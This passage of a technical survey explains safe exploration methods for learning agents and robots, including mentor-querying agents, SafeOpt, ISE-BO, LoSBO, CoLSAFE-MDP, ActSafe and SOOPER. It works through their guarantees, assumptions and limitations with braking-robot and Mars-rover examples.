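| Plaut and colleagues' agent | When the state is unfamiliar, and at random | It sees the whole state; similar states suit similar actions; it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's | Regret and questions both grow more slowly than time | No posterior over environments, but heavy computation and a perfect measure of distance |

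Only the bottom design both handles infinitely many states and compares the agent with its mentor from the start. It does this by not learning from rewards, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to outperform its mentor.

### When the mentor is wrong or absent

None of these agents checks whether its mentor's actions are safe. If a mentor made a fatal mistake once in 100,000 actions, the 6,100 delegations in the example with Kosoy's agent would carry a 6% chance of disaster. The pessimistic agent's guarantee explicitly excludes events that the mentor causes, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues learns to repeat a bad mentor's mistakes.

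Slips also undermine Kosoy's test, which looks for actions the mentor would *never* take. If every hypothesis allowed a one-in-a-million chance of the mentor taking any given action by accident, no action would have zero probability, so the agent would never delegate. A designer could use a small threshold instead of zero, but Kosoy's proof does not cover that case.

A mentor can be safe without being able to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions only because those sequences are too complicated for anyone to carry out by chance. This is a problem for systems that rely on a supervisor to spot and block dangerous actions. It matters less when the mentor chooses the action, unless the agent has already reached a situation the mentor has never seen.

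All five designs assume that the mentor responds at once. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. A robot in a corridor can stop and wait for an answer, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an existing program that is safe but mediocre as the mentor. That would solve the availability problem, as long as the program is safe in the situations where the agent calls on it.

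### Hazards missing from the agent's models

Four of the designs assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, so a broken gas sensor that no hypothesis allows for would mislead these agents too. If the mentor might go through the door under every hypothesis of Kosoy's agent, the agent will go through without asking, even if a real mentor would refuse. Asking to gain information does not help either, because an agent expects to learn nothing about a possibility it has not considered.

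Plaut and colleagues' agent needs no prior over environments, but it needs a distance measure that reflects everything relevant to safety. If the robot's description of its state omits the gas level, a door with a leak behind it looks identical to one the mentor went through yesterday. The distance is then zero, so the robot goes in. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement for such a measure to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem for machine learning.

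### Acting alone

Even with a perfect mentor and a prior that includes the truth, Mentee can make a fatal choice after it stops asking. Suppose going through the door earns 1 a day if there is no leak, the detour earns 0.5 a day, and an explosion reduces earnings to zero forever. The robot puts the chance of a leak at 10%. Its mentor knows there is a leak and always takes the detour.

Mentee learns from this that the mentor takes detours, but not that the room is dangerous, because the mentor's choices affect only one of Mentee's two posteriors, the one about the mentor. It still expects 0.9 a day from going in and 0.5 from the detour, so it goes in once it acts alone.

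Kosoy's agent would draw the right conclusion because its hypotheses link the mentor to the environment. If there were no leak, going in would be the best action, and a sane mentor would do it more than, say, 10% of the time. So each detour the agent sees after delegating is evidence of a leak. After 65 detours, the probability it assigns to the room being safe has fallen from 90% to below 1%.

That inference depends on the mentor being willing to enter safe rooms. If the mentor avoided every closed door out of habit, Kosoy's agent would also conclude that a safe room was dangerous, and it would lose 0.5 a day for as long as it took the detour.

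## How can an agent learn what is safe by trying only safe things?

An agent with no mentor can still find out which actions are dangerous if it knows at least one safe action to start from. It tests that action, uses the result to judge similar ones, and tries a new action only when it can certify from its data that the action is safe. The simplest case is choosing the settings of a machine. An unknown function f gives the safety margin f(x) of each setting x, and a setting is safe if its margin is at least zero. Testing one setting does not affect how the machine would behave at the others.

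Suppose an engineer wants to run the warehouse robot faster. In each trial, the robot drives towards a barrier at a chosen speed and brakes at a fixed line. The engineer measures how far short of the barrier it stops. A speed is unsafe if the robot would hit the barrier. At the start, the engineer knows only that 1 m/s is safe.

### Predicting the result of an untried speed

A Gaussian process uses the margins at tested speeds to predict the margins at others. Its kernel specifies how closely the margins at two speeds should agree. A common choice is

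k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly a result at one speed stops being informative about others. Let ℓ be 1 m/s, and suppose the engineer initially expects a margin of 0 at every speed, give or take 1 m. After one test at speed x₀ with reading y and noise variance σ_ν², the prediction at speed x has

mean μ(x) = k(x, x₀) × y / (1 + σ_ν²)

variance σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₀)² / (1 + σ_ν²)

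If the robot stops 1 m short at 1 m/s and the reading has about 0.1 m of noise, the predictions are as follows.

| Speed (m/s) | Predicted margin (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Margin minus two standard deviations (m) | Chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | over 99.9% |
| 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 97% |
| 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.84 | 81% |
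| 3.0 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 55% |

The agent certifies a speed if μ(x) − β × σ(x) is at least zero, where β is the number of standard deviations in the error bar. With β = 2, the safe set runs from 1 m/s to about 1.46 m/s. Under the model, a speed at the upper edge has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later work builds. It looks for the setting with the highest value of f while testing only settings above a safety threshold. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how fast f can change. If the robot's brakes always slow it by 2 m/s² or more, then below 4 m/s each extra 1 m/s of speed adds at most 2 m to its stopping distance, so L is 2. In each round, SafeOpt

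1. updates the error bar at every setting;
2. certifies any setting x′ for which some certified setting x has a lower bound of at least L times the distance from x to x′;
3. picks out the certified settings that might be the best, and those where a good result would certify something new;
4. tests whichever of these has the widest error bar.

After the first trial, the lower bound at 1 m/s is 0.79 m. Dividing by 2 gives 0.40, so SafeOpt certifies speeds up to about 1.40 m/s.

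Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within ε of the best it can reach. The proof requires an error bar √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) standard deviations wide at test t, where B limits how large and how wiggly f can be and γ is the most information, in nats, that t tests could provide. With γ at 5 and δ at 1%, that is more than 1,000 standard deviations by the hundredth test. If the robot could reach 50 speeds and the engineer wanted to find one whose margin is within 0.1 m of the best, the proof would guarantee success only after more than two trillion tests.

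### Testing for information about safety

SafeOpt prefers settings with wide error bars, but uncertainty about a setting's margin is only loosely related to how much a test there would reveal about the safety of others. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measured the second quantity directly. Their method, ISE, picks the certified setting x whose result would provide the most information about whether some setting z is safe:

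I(x; z) = H[ safe(z) ] − E[ H[ safe(z) | result at x ] ]

This is expected information gain with safety as its target. In the earlier footbridge example, a robot with that target had equal reason to read the strain gauge or drive onto the bridge. ISE removes the dangerous option by choosing x only from the safe set, while z can be anywhere.

The average over possible results has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximated the entropy. Let R be μ(z)/σ(z), the number of standard deviations between the prediction at z and the safety threshold. Then, in bits,

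H[ safe(z) ] ≈ exp( −0.46R² )

At two standard deviations this gives 0.159 bits, and the exact value is 0.157. With this approximation, the average can be worked out exactly:

I(x; z) ≈ exp( −0.46R² ) − √( (1 − r²) / (1 − 0.08r²) ) × exp( −0.46R² / (1 − 0.08r²) )

Here r² is the squared correlation between f(x) and f(z), multiplied by σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + σ_ν²). It is close to 1 when a test at x would almost determine the margin at z, and close to 0 when f(x) and f(z) are nearly uncorrelated or the test is very noisy.

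For the robot after its first trial, the most that a test at each certified speed could reveal about the safety of any one speed is:

| Speed tested (m/s) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 1.15 | 0.17 |
| 1.30 | 0.32 |
| 1.45 | 0.41 |

ISE therefore tests at the edge of the safe set. Repeating the trial at 1 m/s would add almost no information, because its estimate of the margin at that speed is already precise.

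The 0.41 bits concern a speed of about 1.9 m/s, which balances the robot's uncertainty against closeness to the tested speed. The robot is already 97% sure that 1.5 m/s is safe, so it has little left to learn about that speed. It is very unsure whether 3 m/s is safe (0.99 bits of entropy), but testing 1.45 m/s would remove only 0.08 bits because the two speeds are too far apart. If the robot tests 1.45 m/s and stops 0.9 m short, roughly as the model predicted, the safe set grows to about 1.93 m/s.

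Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that expands the safe set first and optimises afterwards. They ran each method for 100 tests on each of 100 two-dimensional functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that the methods assumed. ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant they tried, and it did about as well as a variant that needs no such constant. For every method, between 0.01% and 0.05% of tests were unsafe.

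StageOpt's results depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant L. On the function e^(−x) + 0.05, which levels off just above the safety threshold, a low L made the algorithm waste tests deep inside the safe region, while a high L made it rule out further expansion.

ISE also does not need a grid. Bottero and colleagues gave StageOpt a grid with 700 points per dimension. That makes 490,000 points in two dimensions but would make 168 trillion in five, where ISE still worked. In nine and ten dimensions, they restricted each search to a random line and made readings noisier in one half of the space. ISE found better settings than the StageOpt methods, which ignore noise when choosing what to test. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, however, ISE and StageOpt needed similar numbers of tests.

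### Adding the search for the best setting

An engineer usually wants to find the best safe setting rather than map all of them. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, published by the same team in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, therefore adds a second information gain, taken from an existing method called max-value entropy search (MES). It measures how much a test would reveal about the highest value the objective can reach. The combined method, ISE-BO, tests the certified setting for which the larger of the two gains is greatest.

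An agent that searches for the optimum only inside the safe set can miss a better one that it has not yet certified as safe. Suppose the robot is trying to minimize energy use, and the slowest speeds look best within the safe set. MES would keep testing slow speeds even if the true optimum were a faster speed that the robot had not yet certified. MES restricted to the safe set did very badly when the objective and the safety margin were separate random functions. It did about as well as ISE-BO when they were the same function, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place for the optimum too.

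The 2022 theorem for ISE guarantees only that if the safe set stops growing, uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* proves that, for a finite list of settings, ISE also eventually certifies the whole reachable set. This set contains every setting that all valid models would certify if their error bars inside the safe set were no wider than ε. If N tests are enough to shrink the error bars to ε while the safe set is not growing, and M settings are truly safe, then M × N tests are enough to certify the reachable set. With a simplified version of the MES term, the combined method also pins down the value of the best reachable setting after (M + 1) × N tests.

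The preprint's experiments used 50 sampled pairs of functions and ran each method for 100 tests. ISE-BO and SafeOpt found similarly good settings, both in these experiments and on a simulated rotary pendulum. The table of safety violations gives 0.001 for ISE-BO and SafeOpt, and 0.379 for MES with no safety limit. It labels these numbers as percentages, but they look like fractions, which would mean that about 38% of the MES tests were unsafe.

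ISE-BO had a clearer advantage on a function with a narrow passage, where the margin fell almost to zero between the starting point and the best safe setting. SafeOpt crossed this passage quickly only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. ISE-BO also did better in four and six dimensions with uneven noise. Its main advantages are therefore that it has one less constant to get wrong and takes noise into account, though it doesn't always need fewer tests.

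ISE-BO gives a bit of information about safety the same weight as a bit about the optimum, so it may use tests to certify that settings are safe even when they could never be the best.

### When the error bar is wrong

ISE and ISE-BO choose where to test by information gain, but their safety depends entirely on the error bar. In their 2022 experiments, Bottero and colleagues set β to 2, a common choice, which limits the risk of each test but not the risk of the whole series. Twenty independent tests with a 2.3% risk each would have a 37% chance of at least one accident.

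Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the theoretical error bar with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They then measured the consequences. A valid error bar has to allow for the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm is a single number for the size and roughness of a function as judged by the kernel, and B in SafeOpt's guarantee is a limit on its square. A newer and much tighter formula is

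β = norm + R × √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where R limits the noise. Since the whole norm goes into β, a function with a norm of 10 needs an error bar of more than ten standard deviations. After its first trial, the robot would then be unable to certify even the speed it had just tested, because ten standard deviations at 1 m/s come to slightly more than the predicted margin of 0.99 m.

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on every function, with 20 tests per run. In the table, 0% performance means a setting at the safety threshold, and 100% means the true optimum.

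| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

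The usual shortcut was unsafe in 4% of all runs and in more than a quarter of the runs on one function. Using the correct norm prevented every violation but left nearly a third of runs stuck at the start. Assuming a larger norm to be cautious left most runs stuck. In practice nobody knows the norm, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) concluded in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a limit on it from what they know about a machine.

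A wrong kernel can be just as dangerous. Suppose the right length scale for the braking robot is 1 m/s but the engineer assumes 2 m/s. After the first trial, the model would certify speeds up to 1.92 m/s instead of 1.46 m/s. The chance of a crash at 1.92 m/s would be 2.3% under this model but 20% under the correct one. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length scale four times too long, roughly one run in ten included an unsafe test, although their average and worst-case figures do not quite agree.

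### Can the agent do without the norm?

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own method. It ignores the Gaussian process when deciding what is safe and uses only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. After a reading y at x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ 0

If the reading at 1 m/s is 1 m, with E at 0.1 m and L at 2, the true margin is at least 0.9 m. Going 0.45 m/s faster can reduce that margin by at most 0.9 m, so the robot can go up to 1.45 m/s. This guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, provided E and L are correct. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to test, so a poor kernel can waste tests but cannot cause an accident.

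The comparison somewhat favors LoSBO, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which a real user could not do. Physics or a detailed simulation may provide a limit, as with the robot's brakes, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding one is not trivial in practice. If worn brakes raised L from 2 to 3, a speed of 1.45 m/s might be unsafe. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable set, though Fiedler and colleagues never saw it fail badly.

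In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the norm from the agent's own data, with statistical guarantees, and tested the method in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum. However, these data come only from settings the agent has already certified, and a function can be smoother there than elsewhere. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) derives error bars that allow for a poorly chosen length scale.

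A weaker safety guarantee, such as a limit on the share of unsafe tests, needs fewer assumptions. The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) kept that share below a chosen target even with the wrong length scale, while SafeOpt violated its safety requirement. Such a limit is useful when an unsafe test only causes a failed run, but not when it injures someone.

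### Safe settings the agent cannot reach

All these methods, including the one in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), need at least one safe setting to start from. That starting point also limits where the agent can end up. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, warns that a poor starting point combined with cautious settings can confine the search to a small region.

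Some machines shake dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly at higher ones. An agent that starts at low speed can test only up to the edge of the dangerous range. The safety margin there is close to zero, so a Lipschitz constant certifies almost nothing beyond it. A Gaussian process doesn't help either, because its predictions return to the prior far from the tested speeds. In the braking example, the prior gives every speed a 50% chance of being safe, and the agent needs nearly 98% to test one. Choosing tests better would not get the agent to the higher safe speeds, because no safe test is informative enough.

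*BOATS* (2024), on controlling vibrations caused by heat and sound, gives an example in which settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe. The best setting was 14, but SafeOpt started in the lower region and never reached it. Sui and colleagues had anticipated this, so their theorem compares SafeOpt only with the best reachable setting.

*GoSafe* (2021) describes a way for robots to cross such gaps. Once the agent has explored the region around its start, it tries uncertified settings elsewhere, but begins each trial from a known safe state and intervenes if the trial starts to go wrong. This can reveal separate safe regions that SafeOpt would never find. But the agent must be able to detect a failure early enough to prevent it, which is possible with a slowly tipping robot but not with an injection.

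## How can an agent explore safely when its actions change its situation?

When an engineer tests a machine's settings, each test starts afresh. An agent that moves around also has to consider where each action leaves it. Suppose a Mars rover can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but slips on climbs steeper than 5 degrees. Driving into a crater with 20-degree sides would do no damage, but the rover could never get out.

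### Exploring only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that an agent should explore only where it can probably get home again. They suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[ probability of reaching home from the agent's position at recall ] ≥ δ

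The average E covers chance, the time of the recall and the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

The constraint applies to whole policies because a list of safe states and actions is not enough. If each crossing of a ledge carries a 1% chance of slipping off, one crossing may be an acceptable risk, but 100 crossings carry a 63% chance of a fall. The agent must also use the same return policy whichever of its hypotheses is true. If one of two tracks leads home and the other into a pit, a way home certainly exists, but a rover that cannot tell the tracks apart has only a 50% chance of taking it.

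Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of puzzles for which no fast method is known. Their proof uses one such puzzle, 3SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the matching exploration problem, the way home has one stage for each condition, with a gate for each of the condition's three parts. A gate is open only if its part holds, and the agent treats every combination of values as possible. The agent has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination opens a gate at every stage, and any such combination solves the puzzle.

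Their practical method instead constrains an estimate that never exceeds the true chance of return. Suppose a robot can drop down any step but climb only one level at a time, and the way back from a certain square is blocked for one of the five equally likely heights of its neighbour. The true chance of return is 80%. If the planner averaged over the five cases, it would treat each attempt to return as having a separate 80% chance of success, and a robot that kept trying would seem certain to succeed. That mistakes epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric uncertainty, since a blocked path stays blocked however often the robot tries it.

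The method therefore subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. If the move works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), or 0.32 here. The estimate v then satisfies

v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32

which gives 60%. The method has doubled the chance of getting stuck from 20% to 40%, so it is more cautious than necessary.

The agent first finds the return policy with the highest estimate from every state. It then finds the exploration policy that earns the most reward and exploration bonus while keeping the average estimate above δ. Standard methods can solve both problems, and the agent solves them again after every move.

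Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map of real Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. The exploration bonus approximated the information the rover would gain about the heights around it.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy of the height map | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 |

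The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest constraint in the table more than doubled what the rover learned. A 98% constraint based on simple averaging did as badly as no constraint. However, the safety level applies to each plan separately, and the rover replans after every step, so a 98% level does not limit the risk over the whole run to 2%.

### When nobody knows which places are safe

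Some states are dangerous even if the agent can leave them. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, study an agent that knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, starts with a few states known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast safety can change with distance. It certifies a new state if nearby measurements show that the state must be safe, and if the agent can get there from the certified states and back without passing through uncertified ones.

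Earlier algorithms of this kind used Gaussian processes, for which the work of an exact update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as many measurements take a thousand times as much work. CoLSAFE-MDP uses a weighted average of nearby readings instead:

estimate at s = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the reading taken at sᵢ, and the weight K is zero beyond a distance λ. The agent keeps the two sums for every state, and a new reading changes only the sums for states within λ of where it was taken. The work per reading therefore doesn't grow with the number of readings.

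The drawback of averaging nearby readings is that the error bar never shrinks below L × λ, because the places they come from may differ. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a map of 1,600 squares, the error bar is about ±0.15 after ten nearby readings and ±0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below ±0.08. Their reward guarantee depends on this error bar, so with these settings it cannot ensure a reward within 0.16 per step of the best safe policy's.

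CoLSAFE-MDP explores first and pursues reward later. While exploring, it looks for certified states next to states that might be safe, and goes to the certified state with the widest error bar. Murali and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run.

CoLSAFE-MDP was tested on Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, against SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing instead of 10.73, and the later phase took 35 seconds instead of 76. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. The reported numbers of certified states are 1,979 for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so the first cannot be a count of distinct squares. CoLSAFE-MDP also needs more measurements, and saving seconds of computing doesn't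 make up for that when each measurement takes a rover several minutes.

A rover on loose ground may not go where it is steered. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the conditions to random movements whose probabilities the agent knows. A state must be safe in itself, and the agent must have a guaranteed way back from it. Every place the agent might skid to on its way to that state must also meet both conditions.

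### ActSafe: learning how the world moves

Many robots do not know in advance what their actions will do. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, designed an algorithm for agents that learn this in repeated episodes. Each episode has a known cost function, such as 1 for every collision, and the expected total cost must not exceed a limit d. The agent also needs at least one policy that it knows to be safe. ActSafe then works as follows:

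1. It fits a model of the dynamics that predicts the next state with an error bar, and keeps every version of the dynamics consistent with the error bars so far.
2. For each policy, it finds the highest expected cost under any of these versions. Its safe set contains the policies whose worst case stays within d, as well as others similar enough to a safe policy that their cost cannot exceed d.
3. It runs the policy in the safe set that should pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain.
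4. It adds the new data to the model, which narrows the error bars and lets more policies into the safe set.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the task's reward within the safe set.

If the agent maximised reward from the start, it might never collect the data needed to certify the best policy.

The theory uses a Gaussian process, for which a visit to an uncertain place provides a known amount of information. Let γₙ be the most information that n episodes could provide. The agent always picks the most uncertain policy it can safely run, so if large uncertainties remained after many episodes, the information collected would exceed γₙ. As and colleagues use this to prove that the agent comes within ε of the best reward it can safely reach, after a number of episodes n for which

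n / (γₙ × βₙ⁴) ≥ constant × (H + 1) × T⁶ / ε²

βₙ is the width of the error bars in standard deviations, H is the number of times the safe set has to expand, and T is the number of steps in an episode. In the usual formulas, βₙ grows roughly as the square root of γₙ, so n has to grow faster than γₙ³. This holds for very smooth kernels such as the one in the braking example, where γₙ grows only as a power of log n. But T⁶ is a trillion for episodes of 100 steps, so the theorem shows that the agent will eventually succeed without giving a useful estimate of when.

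In simulation, As and colleagues used ActSafe with Gaussian processes to explore a pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each. ActSafe incurred no safety cost, while a version that used only the model's average prediction and an exploration method with no safety limit both did. ActSafe earned somewhat less reward than either because it was more cautious.

For robots controlled from camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Over ten runs per task, it had far lower safety costs than the comparison methods and earned slightly less reward than one of them. On three harder tasks, where the agent received reward only at the goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and exceeded the cost limit once.

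### SOOPER: starting from a cautious policy

ActSafe ignores the task while it explores, so its reward in those episodes can be arbitrarily low. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm designed to let an agent do useful work while it learns. SOOPER starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. This policy may perform poorly, but it must stay within the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that the agent initially considers possible.

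Before each action, SOOPER adds up three quantities: the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way. The agent acts if the total is below the limit and otherwise hands over to the cautious policy. For example, if the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted cost is 3, the agent acts when the penalty is 2 but hands over in a less familiar place where the penalty is 4. The agent always needs a state from which the cautious policy can finish the episode within the limit, rather than the way home that Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needed.

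The agent plans by running its model as a simulator. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid handing over whenever it can do better safely. Its objective is the expected total of

reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) × model uncertainty

where λ₁ is the weight on exploring for reward and λ₂ the weight on enlarging the safe set. Like MaxInfoRL, SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, so it needs no separate exploration phase.

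Wendl and colleagues proved that every episode keeps its expected cost within the limit, and that total regret over N episodes grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ is the maximum information gain. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy it has at the end, while this one also counts the reward lost during learning. If Γ were constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average regret. But Γ grows too, and the limit implies that average regret falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

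In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn on the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit on all five tasks, and no other method that achieved this earned clearly more reward. They then trained a real remote-controlled car to drive round three tyres to a goal, making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the limit and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

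The cautious policy prevents accidents and also helps the agent learn. In one simulated task, the agent had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its cautious policy had trained on. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. An agent that started from the trained policy but braked whenever it was in danger stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Exploring without a task

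Sometimes a designer wants an agent to get to know a place before anyone has chosen a task. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, have the agent maximise state entropy while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below d. Their algorithm gives cost a weight w and adjusts it after every batch of episodes:

new w = max( 0, w + step size × (average cost − d) )

If the limit is 10, the average cost is 14 and the step size is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.04. It rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the method does not prevent violations during training.

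In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train an agent to explore in a controlled environment where safety violations do no harm. Once the real task is known and violations are no longer acceptable, this agent guides a second one until the second is reliable.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, note that a weight adjusted in this way can make the policy swing back and forth across the limit. They instead maximise

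state-action entropy − β × (amount over the limit)²

State-action entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over pairs of states and actions, so it rewards varied actions as well as varied states. The squared penalty is tiny just above the limit, so the best policy may exceed the limit slightly. If each extra unit of cost adds one unit of entropy, the best policy exceeds the limit by 1/(2β), where β is the penalty's weight, or by 0.005 when β is 100. Wolf and colleagues proved that the final policy comes within ε of the best entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε on average. The number of trial runs needed grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. In a small grid world, 92% of the policies from the last part of training were within 0.01 of the limit, compared with 51% for an earlier method with an adjustable weight.

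### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 trips. A designer who calls it safe might mean that it will never hit anything, that it will hit something on at most 1% of trips, or that its average damage score per trip is at most 0.01. The 1% limit allows collisions on 100 trips, however serious they are. The limit on average damage allows 100 collisions that score 1 each, or a single collision that scores 100.

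A limit on average harm also restricts how often serious harm can happen. If an injury counts as 1,000 units of harm and the limit is an average of 1 unit per trip, injuries can happen on at most one trip in 1,000. A limit of zero would rule out injuries, but the theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER assume bell-curve noise, which could in principle push a robot anywhere, including somewhere it causes an injury.

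The strictest option is to forbid some actions outright. *Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule to restrict which actions the agent can take in each state. Someone has to know the right rule beforehand, and a rule that checks only the immediate action could still let a rover drive into the crater.

| Method | What it guarantees | When | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* | Never takes a forbidden action | Always | The rule is correct |
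| CoLSAFE-MDP | Never enters an unsafe state, with high probability | Whole run | Known movements, Lipschitz constant and safe starting states |
| Shinde and colleagues, version for a finite set of states | Never enters an unsafe state if its error bars are right | Whole run | Known probabilities of movement and safe starting states |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Rarely gets stranded | Each plan | Accurate beliefs about the terrain |
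| ActSafe | Low cost on average | Every episode | Valid error bars and a safe starting policy |
| SOOPER | Low cost on average | Every episode | Valid error bars and a cautious policy that is safe everywhere it might start |
| CEM | Low cost on average, approximately | After training | Violations during training are acceptable |
| Wolf and colleagues | Low cost on average, to within ε | Final policy | Violations during training are acceptable |

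Wendl and colleagues usually measured cost as an average over 128 runs, so a simulated robot that "satisfied the constraint" may have exceeded the limit in some of them. They leave guarantees for particular dangerous states and learning without resets to future work. ActSafe and SOOPER both assume that the agent returns to a starting position after every episode, so neither theorem covers a robot that has destroyed itself and cannot return to its starting position.

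### Harms missing from the cost function

All these guarantees apply only to the cost or safety function the designer supplies. In the race car experiment, the cost was the car's kinetic energy while it was touching a tyre, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. If someone had walked into the arena, hitting them would have added nothing to this cost, so the car could have done it without exceeding its limit. If the car's model had included the person's position, the bonus for uncertainty might even have drawn the car towards them, because the model would not yet have learned how people react to an approaching car.

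A return constraint, which requires an agent to be able to get home, covers some harms that nobody thought to list. For example, a rover that judges safety by slope alone would treat a flat patch of soft sand as safe, but a return constraint would make it avoid the sand if its beliefs included the possibility of getting stuck there. The constraint would not stop the rover from crushing an instrument left by an earlier mission, because the rover could still drive home afterward.

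### When neural networks replace the Gaussian process

The theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER require error bars that contain the true dynamics. A neural network with random starting weights contains no information about the world, so As and colleagues gave the camera-based agents 200,000 steps of practice, less than 5% of all the data, during which violations did not count. A designer would need to collect this data somewhere harmless, because an untrained agent is likely to have many of its accidents during this practice.

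The theoretical safety margins are also too wide to use. In SOOPER's theorem, the penalty for each unit of model uncertainty is

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √k) × β / σ

where γ is now the discount factor, k the number of state variables, σ the noise and C at least the highest possible cost of one step. With C at 1, γ at 0.99, k at 4, β at 2 and σ at 0.1, this comes to 5,940. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 6 to the predicted cost of every step, even if no step could really cost more than 1, and the cautious policy would rarely give up control. Wendl and colleagues treated the penalty as an adjustable setting in their experiments. Larger values made the agent keep to its limit more reliably, and smaller ones earned more reward.

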